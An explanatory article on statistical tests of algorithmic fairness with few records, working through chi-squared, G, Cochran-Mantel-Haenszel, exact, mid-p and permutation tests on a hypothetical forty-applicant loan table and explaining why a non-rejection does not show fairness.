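# Testing algorithmic decisions for fairness with small samples: conditional independence tests and what their results mean

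## What does it mean to test fairness as conditional independence?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as loan approvals, insurance prices, hiring screens or face recognition matches, treat groups of people equally. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the decision should not depend. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair system, according to *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022). Many of the widely used ones require the decision and the protected attribute to be statistically unrelated among people who are alike in some stated respect. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and they have long had tests for it.

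An auditor with records of many thousands of decisions can apply such a test with some confidence, but auditors often have only a few dozen. With so few records, the test may miss a large disparity more often than it finds it. These misses are more harmful because readers easily take them as evidence that there is no disparity.

### Independence in a table of loans

A hypothetical lender has forty applicants, twenty each from groups A and B. In each group, ten applicants are in a higher income band and ten are in a lower one.

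| Income band | Group A: loans | Group B: loans | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 points |
| Lower | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 points |
| Both together | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 30 points |

A disparity is the difference between two groups in a rate, here the approval rate, in percentage points.

Two discrete variables X and Y are independent, written X ⊥ Y, if for every pair of values x and y

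P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y).

X and Y are independent if knowing Y gives no information about X. Let D stand for the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and G for the group. Half of the forty applicants got a loan and half belong to group A, so if D and G were exactly independent, a quarter of the applicants, or ten people, would be members of A with a loan, but the table has thirteen.

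Conditional independence is the same rule applied separately at each value of a third variable. X and Y are independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if for every value z

P(X = x and Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) × P(Y = y | Z = z).

Cases that share a value of Z form a stratum, so each income band in the loan table is a stratum. In the higher band, 13 of 20 people got a loan. If loans were independent of group within that band, A would be expected to get 6.5 of them, but A got 8. In the lower band, A would be expected to get 3.5 loans and got 5. Conditional independence has to hold in every stratum, so unequal rates in a single band violate it.

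A lender's decisions can be independent of group within strata without being independent overall, and vice versa. Suppose a second lender approves 80% of applicants in the higher band and 40% in the lower band, regardless of group. If 15 of its 20 applicants from A are in the higher band but only 5 of its 20 from B are, A gets 14 loans and B gets 10. The groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points overall but are the same within each band.

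*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) observes that when Z has only a few values, the problem essentially reduces to testing ordinary independence within each value, provided there are enough data points. A small audit may well have too few data points for this.

### Four fairness criteria in one notation

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort the statistical criteria into three families, which they call independence, separation and sufficiency. All three are statements about the decision (or the score behind it), the group and the true outcome. For a loan the true outcome is whether the applicant would repay; call it R, with 1 for repayment. Four criteria that auditors often meet then look like this:

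| Criterion | Statement | What the auditor holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | D ⊥ G | Nothing |
| Conditional demographic parity | D ⊥ G given Z | A chosen characteristic, such as income band |
| Equalised odds | D ⊥ G given R | The true outcome |
| Predictive parity | R ⊥ G given D = 1 | A favourable decision |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, means equal approval rates in the two groups. Conditional demographic parity means equal approval rates within every stratum of Z. For a yes-or-no decision, equal rates are equivalent to independence. For a price, independence is stricter because the whole distribution of prices has to match. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses a weaker condition, which requires only equal average prices.

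Equalised odds belongs to the separation family. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups (equal true positive rates), and that people who would default also have the same chance in both groups (equal false positive rates). Some auditors check only one of these conditions. Hurlin and colleagues use the usual names, equal opportunity for the condition on people who would repay and predictive equality for the condition on people who would default.

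To test predictive parity, the auditor instead looks only at people who got a loan and compares the share of each group that repaid. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) treats this as a relaxation of sufficiency, which requires the outcome to be independent of the group at every value of the prediction.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 50% in the other would. The lender satisfies equalised odds by approving 90% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. In the first group, 72% of applicants get loans and repay them and 6% get loans and default, so 92% of loans are repaid. In the second group, these shares are 45% and 15%, so 75% of loans are repaid. Predictive parity fails by 17 points because the lender meets equalised odds while repayment rates differ. *Classification* proves generally that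 separation and sufficiency cannot both hold when the groups differ in the rate of good outcomes and the classifier makes some false positives.

The loan table has no repayment column, so it can be used to test only demographic parity and its conditional version. Real lenders have a similar gap in their records because they observe defaults only among the people they lent to, a problem called selective labels. A lender can therefore check predictive parity from its own records, but to check equalised odds it would need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

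### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

An auditor who knew the whole joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes could check directly whether the criterion holds, without a test. With only a sample, some disparity will nearly always appear even if the system is fair, so the auditor has to judge whether it is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Huang and Hooker stress that pricing algorithms are usually deterministic, meaning that the same profile always gets the same price. In their framework, the randomness comes from which profiles the auditor happens to see. The auditor can observe the 30-point gap among the forty applicants without a test, but needs one to support a claim about everyone to whom the lender's rule applies.

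The null hypothesis of fairness is that the decision D and the protected attribute G are independent, within every stratum if the data are stratified. For the lender, this is D ⊥ G | Z, where Z is the income band. If the null hypothesis is true, the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each band, and the gaps in the table come from chance differences in who applied.

A p-value measures how well the data fit that hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that a chosen measure of distance from the hypothesis would be at least as large as the one observed, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. For the loan table, we can calculate it by counting. We hold the number of loans fixed at 13 in the higher band and 7 in the lower. There are 77,520 ways to give 13 loans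 to the 20 people in the higher band and the same number of ways to give 7 loans to the 20 people in the lower band, which makes about six billion allocations in total. Under the null hypothesis, all of them are equally likely. Group A gets 10 loans on average across these allocations, and it got 13 in the table. In 10% of the allocations, group A's total is at least three loans away from 10 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.10. Other tests measure the distance differently and will give other p-values for the same forty people.

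That figure was calculated by assuming the lender is fair, so it does not mean there is a 10% probability that the lender is fair. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found in a review of 55 studies that this confusion is common, even among people with advanced training. Greenland and colleagues also warn that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind the test. The 0.10 would no longer have its usual meaning if several applicants came from one household and the lender judged them together, or if the auditor ran five tests and reported the one with the most convenient result.

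Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a cut-off for the p-value, usually 5%. This is the nominal level, the false alarm rate the test is meant to have. If the p-value is at or below it, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. Here the p-value of 0.10 is above 0.05, so the result is a non-rejection, which does not show that the lender is fair.

A test's size is its actual false alarm rate, which can differ from the nominal level. In this example, the size is 2% and the nominal level is 5%, because loans come in whole numbers. Group A received 13 loans, which gives a p-value of 0.10. With 14 loans, the p-value would have been 0.02. No allocation gives a p-value between these two, so the auditor rejects only when A gets at least 14 loans or at most 6. If the lender is fair, that happens in 2% of audits with these loan totals.

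Power is the probability that the test rejects when a disparity of a stated size exists. Suppose the lender's true approval rates are those in the table, with group B 30 points behind in both bands, and a new set of forty applicants again receives 13 loans in the higher band and 7 in the lower. The same counting test would reject in about 41% of such audits and fail to detect the disparity in the other 59%. A power figure can be interpreted only alongside the disparity it refers to, because the same test has more power against a gap of 50 points and less against one of 10.

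Textbooks call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed disparity a Type II error. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes a test that never makes either error as an idealisation that no real test achieves.

### Why fairness is usually the null hypothesis

Assuming independence is partly a matter of mathematical convenience. Independence is an exact claim, so together with the loan totals it determines how often each possible table should occur. Assuming unfairness wouldn't determine this, because the disparity could be anything from a fraction of a percentage point to 100 points.

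There is also a legal reason for testing fairness this way. Under American disparate impact law in lending, a plaintiff must first show that a practice adversely affected a protected group. Hurlin and colleagues match that step to a test whose null hypothesis is equal treatment, so the lender is presumed fair unless the evidence shows otherwise. They also see an advantage in letting the auditor use the significance level to set the probability of wrongly declaring a model unfair. That protection is valuable to a lender facing a lawsuit or a scandal. The significance level does not limit the probability of the opposite mistake, clearing an unfair model.

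So the audit begins by assuming fairness, and a failure to reject that assumption can easily be mistaken for evidence that it is true. The same paper makes this mistake. Its tests for gender discrimination rejected fairness when the credit scoring model used gender explicitly. The introduction reports that most of the models "turn out to be fair" once gender was removed, but the tests had only failed to reject fairness for those models.

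Huang and Hooker cite that work as an example of reliance on significance tests, which they object cannot supply positive evidence of fairness. The objection has some force in regulation, because Colorado and New York now require firms to demonstrate that their pricing systems do not discriminate. Under a conventional test, a firm does not have to demonstrate anything, and having too little data makes it more likely to pass. Huang and Hooker therefore reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as a stated tolerance.

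### What the choice of criterion leaves open

Even perfect knowledge of the population would not settle whether a system is just. *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Its hiring satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse, and the company has created a bad record for their group.

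Sufficiency has a comparable weakness, according to *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022). Suppose a bank's credit card limits depend on race, and a model predicts those limits accurately, including the racial differences. Among people with the same predicted limit, race then provides almost no further information about the actual limit, so sufficiency holds or nearly holds. Under the paper's causal definition of fairness, sufficiency does not distinguish fair predictions from unfair ones.

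An algorithm can also fail a fairness criterion without leaving the protected group worse off. Hurlin and colleagues point to car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history. Charging both the same price would make women pay more than their risk warrants.

Choosing the conditioning variable is also a normative decision, and it can't be settled by a test. An auditor who compares applicants within income bands accepts that a lender may treat the bands differently. Whether that is acceptable depends on why incomes differ and what a loan is for, and the forty records contain no information about either. A badly chosen variable can hide discrimination completely. *Classification* describes an employer who requires unnecessary educational qualifications because one group has fewer of them. An auditor who compares only applicants with equal education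 will find no discrimination.

Such disputes arise in real audits. Huang and Hooker analysed car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers. Premiums averaged $482 a year in zip codes where at least half the residents were non-white and $356 in the others, a raw gap of $126. When they adjusted for average insurance losses in each area and for location in Chicago, the gap ranged from $34 to $158 depending on the insurer. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed the same data earlier, the insurance industry objected that average losses in an area are a poor stand-in for each insurer's own model of risk.

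## How do the standard tests produce a p-value?

Counting allocations of loans gave a p-value of 0.10 for the forty applicants. Other standard tests give p-values from 0.053 to 0.20 for the same applicants. In every test, the auditor reduces the table to a single number, the test statistic, which grows as the data move away from independence within the income bands. The auditor then finds the p-value from a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each value of the statistic if the lender is fair. The results differ because the tests use different statistics, different reference distributions, or both.

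### Pearson's chi-squared test and the G-test

Both tests compare each count in the table with an expected count, the count that independence would predict given the totals:

expected count = group total × outcome total / stratum total.

For group A's loans in the higher band, this is 10 × 13 / 20 = 6.5. The same rule gives the other expected counts, shown here in brackets:

| Higher band | Loan | Refusal |
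|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 (6.5) | 2 (3.5) |
| Group B | 5 (6.5) | 5 (3.5) |

Pearson's statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count, over every cell of every stratum:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

In the higher band, every cell's count differs from its expected count by 1.5. The two loan cells contribute 1.5² / 6.5 = 0.35 each and the two refusal cells contribute 1.5² / 3.5 = 0.64 each, which makes 1.98 for the band. In the lower band, the differences are the same and the expected counts for loans and refusals are swapped, so it also contributes 1.98, and the total is 3.96.

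In large samples from a fair lender, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The degrees of freedom are the number of variables in the sum. A two-by-two table has one degree of freedom, because once the auditor knows the row and column totals, one cell determines the other three. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1). For stratified data, Averin and colleagues say to add these up over the strata, so the two income bands give two degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a value above x is e^(−x/2), so the p-value is e^(−1.98) = 0.14. To reject at the 5% level, the auditor would have needed a statistic of at least 5.99.

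The G-test uses the same expected counts and the same degrees of freedom but measures the distance with logarithms:

G = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / expected).

Cells with more people than expected add to the sum and cells with fewer subtract from it, but the total can't be negative. Each income band contributes 2.03, so G is 4.05 and the p-value is 0.13.

G is also related to conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, once the stratum is known. This quantity is zero only under conditional independence. The *independence-tests* manual page for bnlearn, an R package for learning networks of related variables, states that mutual information and the likelihood ratio statistic G differ by a factor of 2n, where n is the sample size. Dividing the lender's G of 4.05 by 80 therefore gives an estimate of 0.051.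 The estimate is easy to over-interpret because it is positive in almost any sample. A fair lender with the same loan totals would show about 0.03 on average.

Neither statistic depends on the direction of the differences. If group B had been ahead by 30 points in the lower band and behind by 30 points in the higher one, χ² and G would have been the same. Such tests are called omnibus tests because they respond to any departure from independence in any stratum.

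### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test is directional because it adds up the strata's differences with their signs and squares only the total. For each stratum, the auditor needs only one cell, such as the number of loans to group A, because the other three follow from it and the stratum's row and column totals.

Over both bands, group A got 13 loans where independence predicts 10. To judge whether a surplus of three is large, the auditor needs its variance under the null hypothesis. Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2015), in *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, give the variance for one stratum as

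V = m × n × z × (N − z) / (N² × (N − 1)),

where m and n are the sizes of the two groups, z is the number of loans and N is the number of people in the stratum. Each income band has V = 10 × 10 × 13 × 7 / (400 × 19) = 1.197. The test statistic is

CMH = (Σ (observed − expected))² / Σ V = 3² / 2.395 = 3.76.

The auditor compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many strata there are, because the test combines the differences into one number before squaring it. The p-value is 0.053. This is less than half of Pearson's p-value, even though the statistic is slightly smaller than Pearson's 3.96, because with one degree of freedom a statistic above 3.84 is enough to reject at the 5% level.

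A stratum contributes to the test only if it contains both groups and both outcomes, as the two income bands do. If everyone in it gets a loan, nobody does, or only one group is present, its variance is zero.

The p-value of 0.053 comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is continuous and fits these data rather poorly because group A's total can only be a whole number. A continuity correction adjusts for this by moving the observed surplus half a loan towards zero, which gives (3 − 0.5)² / 2.395 = 2.61 and a p-value of 0.11. The R Project's code for its statistical software applies the correction only when the surplus is at least half a loan. The function makes the correction unless the user turns it off, according to R Documentation's *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Chi-Squared Test for Count Data*. Two auditors could therefore run the same named test on the same data and report different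 p-values, 0.053 and 0.11.

Martín Andrés and colleagues describe a small cancer trial with three strata in which the correction raised the one-sided p-value from 0.076 to 0.157. An exact calculation gave 0.156. For the loan table too, the corrected p-value is closer to the exact one, which is 0.10.

Cochran's original version of the variance formula has N³ where the formula above has N² × (N − 1). The same paper calls the two versions very similar, and in most data they are. For the loan table, however, using N³ replaces a factor of 19 with 20, which lowers the uncorrected p-value from 0.053 to 0.047, just enough to reject fairness at the 5% level.

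The R manual also warns that the chi-squared approximation is valid only if the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. The odds ratio here is the odds of getting a loan in group A divided by the odds in group B. If the lender is fair, every odds ratio is 1 and the condition holds, so the condition matters mainly for what the test can detect when the lender is unfair. In the loan table, the odds ratio is exactly 4 in both bands, which suits the CMH test best.

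### The conditional exact test and the mid-p correction

An exact test does without the smooth curve and calculates the p-value from the possible tables themselves. The counting test from the previous section is the conditional version, which holds fixed the group sizes and the number of loans in each stratum. If the lender is fair, the probability that group A gets x of the z loans in a stratum is then

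P(x) = C(m, x) × C(n, z − x) / C(N, z),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. For a single table it leads to Fisher's exact test, as Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, explain. In the higher band, the probability that A gets exactly 8 of the 13 loans is 45 × 252 / 77,520, or 14.6%.

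With several strata, the auditor multiplies the probabilities for the separate strata and adds the products for all combinations that give group A the same total. The statistician Birch introduced this extension. For the loan table, A gets 13 loans with probability 4.00%, 14 with 0.89%, and 15 or more with 0.13%, which add up to 5.02%. The other tail has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. Fisher's test on either band alone gives 0.35, so combining the bands strengthens the evidence.

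The mid-p correction includes only half the probability of the observed total in the p-value, whereas an ordinary p-value includes all of it. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* describes the calculation for paired data, and the same method works here. The auditor subtracts half the probability of the observed total from the one-sided p-value, then doubles the result. For the lender, this gives 2 × (5.02% − 2.00%), or 0.06.

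The mid-p correction offsets an upward bias in p-values from discrete data. If the null hypothesis is true, a one-sided p-value averages one half with continuous data and more than one half with discrete data. Counting only half the probability of the observed result brings the average back to one half. However, the corrected test no longer guarantees that the false alarm rate stays at or below the nominal level. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, still recommend the correction based on simulations of adverse impact analyses, which compare two groups' success rates in hiring or promotion.

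### Permutation tests within strata

The exact test is easy to calculate for a total, but an auditor may prefer a statistic whose distribution is hard to work out. A permutation test finds the distribution by shuffling:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real data.
2. Within each stratum, shuffle the group labels among the people, leaving every decision where it is.
3. Calculate the statistic again for the shuffled data.
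4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Call the number of repetitions B.
5. Set p = (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose the auditor of the forty applicants uses the distance of A's total from 10 as the statistic and shuffles 999 times. If 99 shuffles give a distance of three or more, the p-value is (1 + 99) / 1,000 = 0.10. The p-value varies from run to run, usually between 0.08 and 0.12 with 999 shuffles. Using all six billion allocations would remove that variation and give the same p-value as the exact test.

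The size of this test can't exceed the nominal level, even in a tiny sample. Take B = 19. If the lender is fair, the group labels within a band are unrelated to the decisions, so every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. The real arrangement is then one of twenty drawn in the same way. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the real arrangement has the largest statistic of the twenty, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20. Ties can only make a rejection rarer. The added 1 in the formula counts the real arrangement among the twenty. Without it, the auditor could get a p-value of zero.

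Ai and Niu (2026) state in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* that the guarantee holds for any statistic and any sample size if the shuffles leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. Permutation versions of the usual tests for categorical data date back at least to *Permutation Testing Improves Bayesian Network Learning* (Tsamardinos and Borboudakis, 2010), which proposed them for small samples.

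Shuffling group labels across the whole sample would break the guarantee. The second lender approves 80% of the higher band and 40% of the lower band regardless of group. Group A gets 14 of the 24 loans because 15 of its 20 members are in the higher band. If the auditor shuffles labels across bands, group A no longer has higher incomes on average, and it gets an average of 12 loans. Its real total of 14 then looks like a surplus of two, even though the lender is fair within each band. Shuffling within bands gives an average of exactly 14. *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence testing* (2026) notes that, in general, ordinary permutation destroys the relationship with the conditioning variable, and names stratified permutation as a remedy when that variable has a limited number of values.

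Income has many more than two values, and grouping them into bands changes the hypothesis, because independence given the band is a different claim from independence given income. Suppose the higher band runs from $40,000 to $80,000, the lender approves everyone above $60,000, and members of group A tend to be near the top of the band. Group A will have a higher approval rate within the band, even though the lender considers only income. A permutation test will then reject too often if it is used to test independence given income, but it may be correct to reject independence given the band.

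*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies this approximation. It improves as the bands get narrower, provided that decision rates change smoothly with income, but narrower bands contain fewer people. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the conditioning variable is continuous, because a test that limited false alarms for every possible fair lender would have no more power than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

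### The UCI and wUCI tests

In *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) calibrate two newer omnibus statistics by shuffling. Their UCI test is based on the squared distance between the true probabilities in a stratum and those that independence would imply. This distance is the sum of [P(group and outcome) − P(group) × P(outcome)]² over all combinations of group and outcome. It is zero only if group and outcome are independent in that stratum.

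Putting the observed frequencies into this formula gives too large an answer on average. In each income band, every cell differs from its value under independence by 1.5 / 20 = 0.075, so the sum is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. But even a fair lender would produce about 0.012 on average by chance. The UCI test removes this bias by using a U-statistic, which is an average over small subsets of the data.

The calculation starts with two applicants, i and j, from the same band. The pair gains 1 point if i is in A and has a loan, and loses 1 point if i is in A and j has a loan. The average score over random pairs equals P(A and loan) − P(A) × P(loan). Squaring one pair's score would bring the bias back, because it would also square the score's random error. Multiplying the scores of two separate pairs avoids this because their errors are independent. This takes four people, so a band with fewer than four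 contributes nothing to the test.

A band of 20 contains 4,845 sets of four, and the U-statistic averages over all of them. Kim and colleagues give a shortcut that needs only the counts:

U = [A₁ + A₂ / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2A₃ / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3)).

In these formulas, o is a cell count, r is its group total and c is its outcome total. A₁ is the sum of o(o − 1) over the cells. A₂ is the sum of r(r − 1) over the groups multiplied by the sum of c(c − 1) over the outcomes. A₃ is the sum of o(r − 1)(c − 1) over the cells. For the higher band these are 98, 35,640 and 1,782, and U is 0.0124. The lower band gives the same value. If the gap in the higher band were only 10 points (7 loans to A and 6 to B), U would be −0.011. U can be negative, even though a true squared distance cannot, because it is an estimate that averages zero for fair lenders and so must sometimes fall below zero.

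The UCI statistic is the sum of each stratum's U multiplied by the number of people in that stratum. For the lender, it is 20 × 0.0124 + 20 × 0.0124 = 0.50. There is no standard table for this statistic, and the theoretical work that introduced it left constants in its cut-off unspecified, so Kim and colleagues shuffle within strata and use the p-value formula from step 5.

The wUCI test adds weights, so a discrepancy counts for less in a common category than in a rare one. Pearson's statistic does something similar by dividing by the expected count, but the wUCI weighting is milder, so a very rare category can't dominate the result. An earlier weighted version set aside part of the sample to estimate the weights. The wUCI test uses all the data both to estimate the weights and to run the test, which is valuable when there are few records.

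### The p-values side by side

| Test of the loan table | Statistic | Reference distribution | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-squared | 3.96 | Chi-squared, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.14 |
| G-test | 4.05 | Chi-squared, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.13 |
| Chi-squared, G, UCI or wUCI by permutation | As above for each test | All shuffles within bands | 0.20 |
| CMH, no continuity correction | 3.76 | Chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom | 0.053 |
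| CMH, continuity correction | 2.61 | Chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom | 0.11 |
| Conditional exact | 13 loans to A | All shuffles within bands | 0.10 |
| Mid-p | 13 loans to A | As above, observed total at half weight | 0.06 |

None of the tests in the table rejects fairness at the 5% level, although group B is 30 points behind in both bands.

The four permutation tests in the third row agree because the groups are the same size and the loan total in one band equals the refusal total in the other. As a result, on all four statistics, an allocation is at least as extreme as the real one if, and only if, A is at least 1.5 loans away from its expected number in both bands or at least 2.5 away in one. This happens in 20% of allocations. The chi-squared curve gives 14% or 13%, which makes the evidence against the lender look stronger than it is by these measures.

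The exact test gives half that p-value because it accounts for direction. If A were 1.5 loans ahead in one band and 1.5 behind in the other, an omnibus test would count that allocation as being as extreme as the real table, but in a directional test the two differences would cancel and give no evidence of unfairness.

The omnibus tests give different results on less regular data. Kim and colleagues applied all four to 4,526 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, to test whether admission was independent of sex within six departments. The permutation p-values were 0.005 for the chi-squared and G-tests, 0.04 for UCI and 0.03 for wUCI. With 199 shuffles, the number used in their simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the evidence against independence from the first two tests could be stronger than their p-values indicate.

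The tests can disagree even without stratification. Choi and colleagues compare two treatments given to ten people each, with one success under the first and five under the second. One form of likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of 0.049, Pearson's test gives 0.051, the mid-p value is 0.076, Fisher's two-sided test gives 0.141, and Pearson's test with a continuity correction gives 0.143. Only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so an auditor who chose a test after seeing the results could reach either conclusion.

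The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests adds further room for this. All the p-values for the loan table are two-sided, so they also count allocations that favour group B. If the auditor had looked only for harm to B, the uncorrected CMH p-value would have been 0.026 and the mid-p value 0.030, both low enough to reject fairness. The exact p-value would have been 0.0502, just too high to reject it. Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, considers one-sided tests inconsistent with American employment law, which protects both groups, and says the auditor should choose between one-sided and two-sided tests before the analysis.

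### Which totals did the design fix?

The exact test holds the number of loans in each band fixed at 13 and 7. Whether that is appropriate has been disputed for more than 70 years, because in many studies those totals are themselves a matter of chance. Three designs for the loan audit lead to three different probability models:

| How the records arose | Totals fixed in advance | Probability model |
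|---|---|---|
| The auditor draws forty applications at random | The forty applications | Multinomial |
| The auditor draws ten applicants from each group in each band | Group sizes in each band | Two binomials per band |
| As in the row above, and the lender has a set number of loans for those applicants in each band | Group sizes and loan totals | Hypergeometric |

The same distinction applies to hiring. If a company has a fixed number of vacancies, the number of people hired is known before anyone applies. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, which examines a federal guideline on selection rates, calculates exact error probabilities under this assumption. If the company instead hires or shortlists everyone who reaches a pass mark, the number isn't known in advance, and Morgan suggests that a model with two binomials may fit better. The same is true of a lender that approves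 everyone above a certain credit score.

Unconditional exact tests fix only the totals that the design fixed. For a single table with fixed group sizes, the auditor ranks all possible tables by how strongly they contradict independence and selects those that rank at least as high as the observed one. The combined probability of these tables under fairness depends on the approval rate common to both groups, which is unknown. The auditor therefore calculates this probability for every possible rate and takes the largest value as the p-value.

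Barnard proposed the first such test in 1945. Boschloo's test ranks the tables by their p-values from Fisher's test, as R Documentation's *Boschloo's test for 2x2 Tables* explains, and is never less powerful than Fisher's test. A worked example in *Fisher's exact test*, a tutorial for the Python library SciPy, compares 22 people who took a drug to prevent mountain sickness with 22 who took a placebo. Seven people in the drug group and 17 in the placebo group fell ill. The one-sided p-value is 0.0029 with Fisher's test and 0.0015 with Boschloo's.

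Conditional and unconditional tests also set their cut-offs differently. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025), on clinical trials, describes a conditional test that has separate cut-offs for each total number of successes, which controls the false alarm rate at every total. The unconditional test has one pair of cut-offs for all totals and controls only the overall false alarm rate, so it can bring that rate closer to the permitted 5%.

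The unconditional approach is harder to extend to strata because each stratum has its own unknown approval rate. Martín Andrés and colleagues test each stratum separately and use the smallest p-value, P₀, to calculate a combined p-value of 1 − (1 − P₀)^J, where J is the number of strata. In their cancer trial, the combined p-value was 0.38 with Fisher's test in each stratum and 0.16 with Barnard's. The exact test on the total also gave 0.16. The method is a poor choice for the lender because it uses only the smallest p-value, and the lender's disparity is spread evenly over the bands. Combining the lender's two Fisher p-values, both 0.35, gives 0.58.

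Researchers disagree about how much information a conditional test loses. Martín Andrés and colleagues cite a loss of up to 26% for a single table. Choi and colleagues argue that the loss is often close to zero, and that the real problem is how few outcomes remain possible once both sets of totals are fixed. The loan table fits their explanation. With only the group sizes fixed, there are 14,641 possible tables. Fixing the loan totals as well leaves 64, and these give only 15 possible totals for group A, which is why no exact p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.10.

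Another argument for conditioning doesn't depend on the design. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) considers the hypothesis that no individual's outcome would change if that individual were in the other group. For the lender, this means that none of the forty decisions depends on group membership, so the number of loans among these forty people would be the same however the group labels fell. A test of that hypothesis therefore has to hold the number of loans fixed. The paper adds that Barnard abandoned his own test. The argument for conditioning is weaker if the auditor wants to compare approval rates among everyone to whom the lender's rule applies, because another sample of forty could easily include a different number of loans.

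The conditional test is valid under all three designs. If its false alarm rate is at most 5% for every possible set of totals, then its overall rate is also at most 5%, whether or not anyone fixed those totals in advance. An auditor can therefore use the test on forty records without knowing how they were selected, provided the selection didn't depend on group and decision together.

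## How often do the tests reject a fair system?

With the nominal level set at 5%, the conditional exact test rejects a fair system at most 5% of the time, and usually much less often when there are only a few dozen records. The large-sample tests can exceed 5%. Suppose the lender from the loan table treats both groups alike and again makes 13 loans in the higher band and 7 in the lower. The exact test then rejects fairness in 2% of audits, Pearson's chi-squared test in 4% and the G-test in 11%.

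### Few tables, few p-values

Suppose three people from each group apply to one branch and three of the six get loans. There are 20 ways to hand out the loans. Only two of them give all three loans to the same group, so the most lopsided result has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. At this branch, Fisher's test can't reject fairness at the 5% level, whatever the lender does. With four people per group, it rejects only if everyone in one group gets a loan and nobody in the other does.

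The test can reach lower p-values with five applicants per group than with fewer. But if the lender approves four of the five applicants from A and one of the five from B, a gap of 60 percentage points, the p-value is still 0.21, because 52 of the 252 possible ways to allocate the five approvals produce a gap at least that large in either direction.

If a fair lender approves half of all applicants, each decision is like a coin toss, so with ten people per group all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of decisions are equally likely. Fisher's test rejects in 13,400 of them, so its size is 1.3%. The table groups these 13,400 patterns by the number of loans or refusals, whichever is smaller, because swapping loans and refusals doesn't change the test's result.

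| Loans (or refusals) in total | Chance of this total | Narrowest split that rejects | Next narrower split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% | 8–2 (p = 0.023) | 7–3 (p = 0.18) |
| 9 | 32.0% | 8–1 (p = 0.005) | 7–2 (p = 0.07) |
| 8 | 24.0% | 7–1 (p = 0.020) | 6–2 (p = 0.17) |
| 7 | 14.8% | 7–0 (p = 0.003) | 6–1 (p = 0.06) |
| 6 | 7.4% | 6–0 (p = 0.011) | 5–1 (p = 0.14) |
| 5 | 3.0% | 5–0 (p = 0.033) | 4–1 (p = 0.30) |
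| 4 or fewer | 1.2% | None | 4–0 (p = 0.09) |

For any given total, the false alarm rate equals the p-value in the third column. With nine loans, for example, a 7–2 split just misses the cut-off and the next possible p-value is 0.005, so the false alarm rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% allowed. The average over all totals is 1.3%. If the lender approves only 10% of applicants, the number of loans rarely reaches five, and the average falls to 0.1%.

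Changing the test doesn't always help. For the loan table, a directional test has a false alarm rate of 2% if it rejects only at 14 loans to A, and 10% if it also rejects at 13. No rate in between is possible without adding a random element to the decision. The CMH test has a rate of 2% with the usual variance formula and 10% with Cochran's original one.

### The minimum attainable p-value

An auditor can find out in advance whether a test could reject by comparing its significance level with the minimum attainable p-value, which is the smallest p-value that any table with the same group sizes and number of loans could produce. This minimum is 0.10 for the branch with three applicants per group and three loans, and 0.09 for ten applicants per group and four loans. The calculation uses only the totals, so the auditor can do it without seeing which group got the loans.

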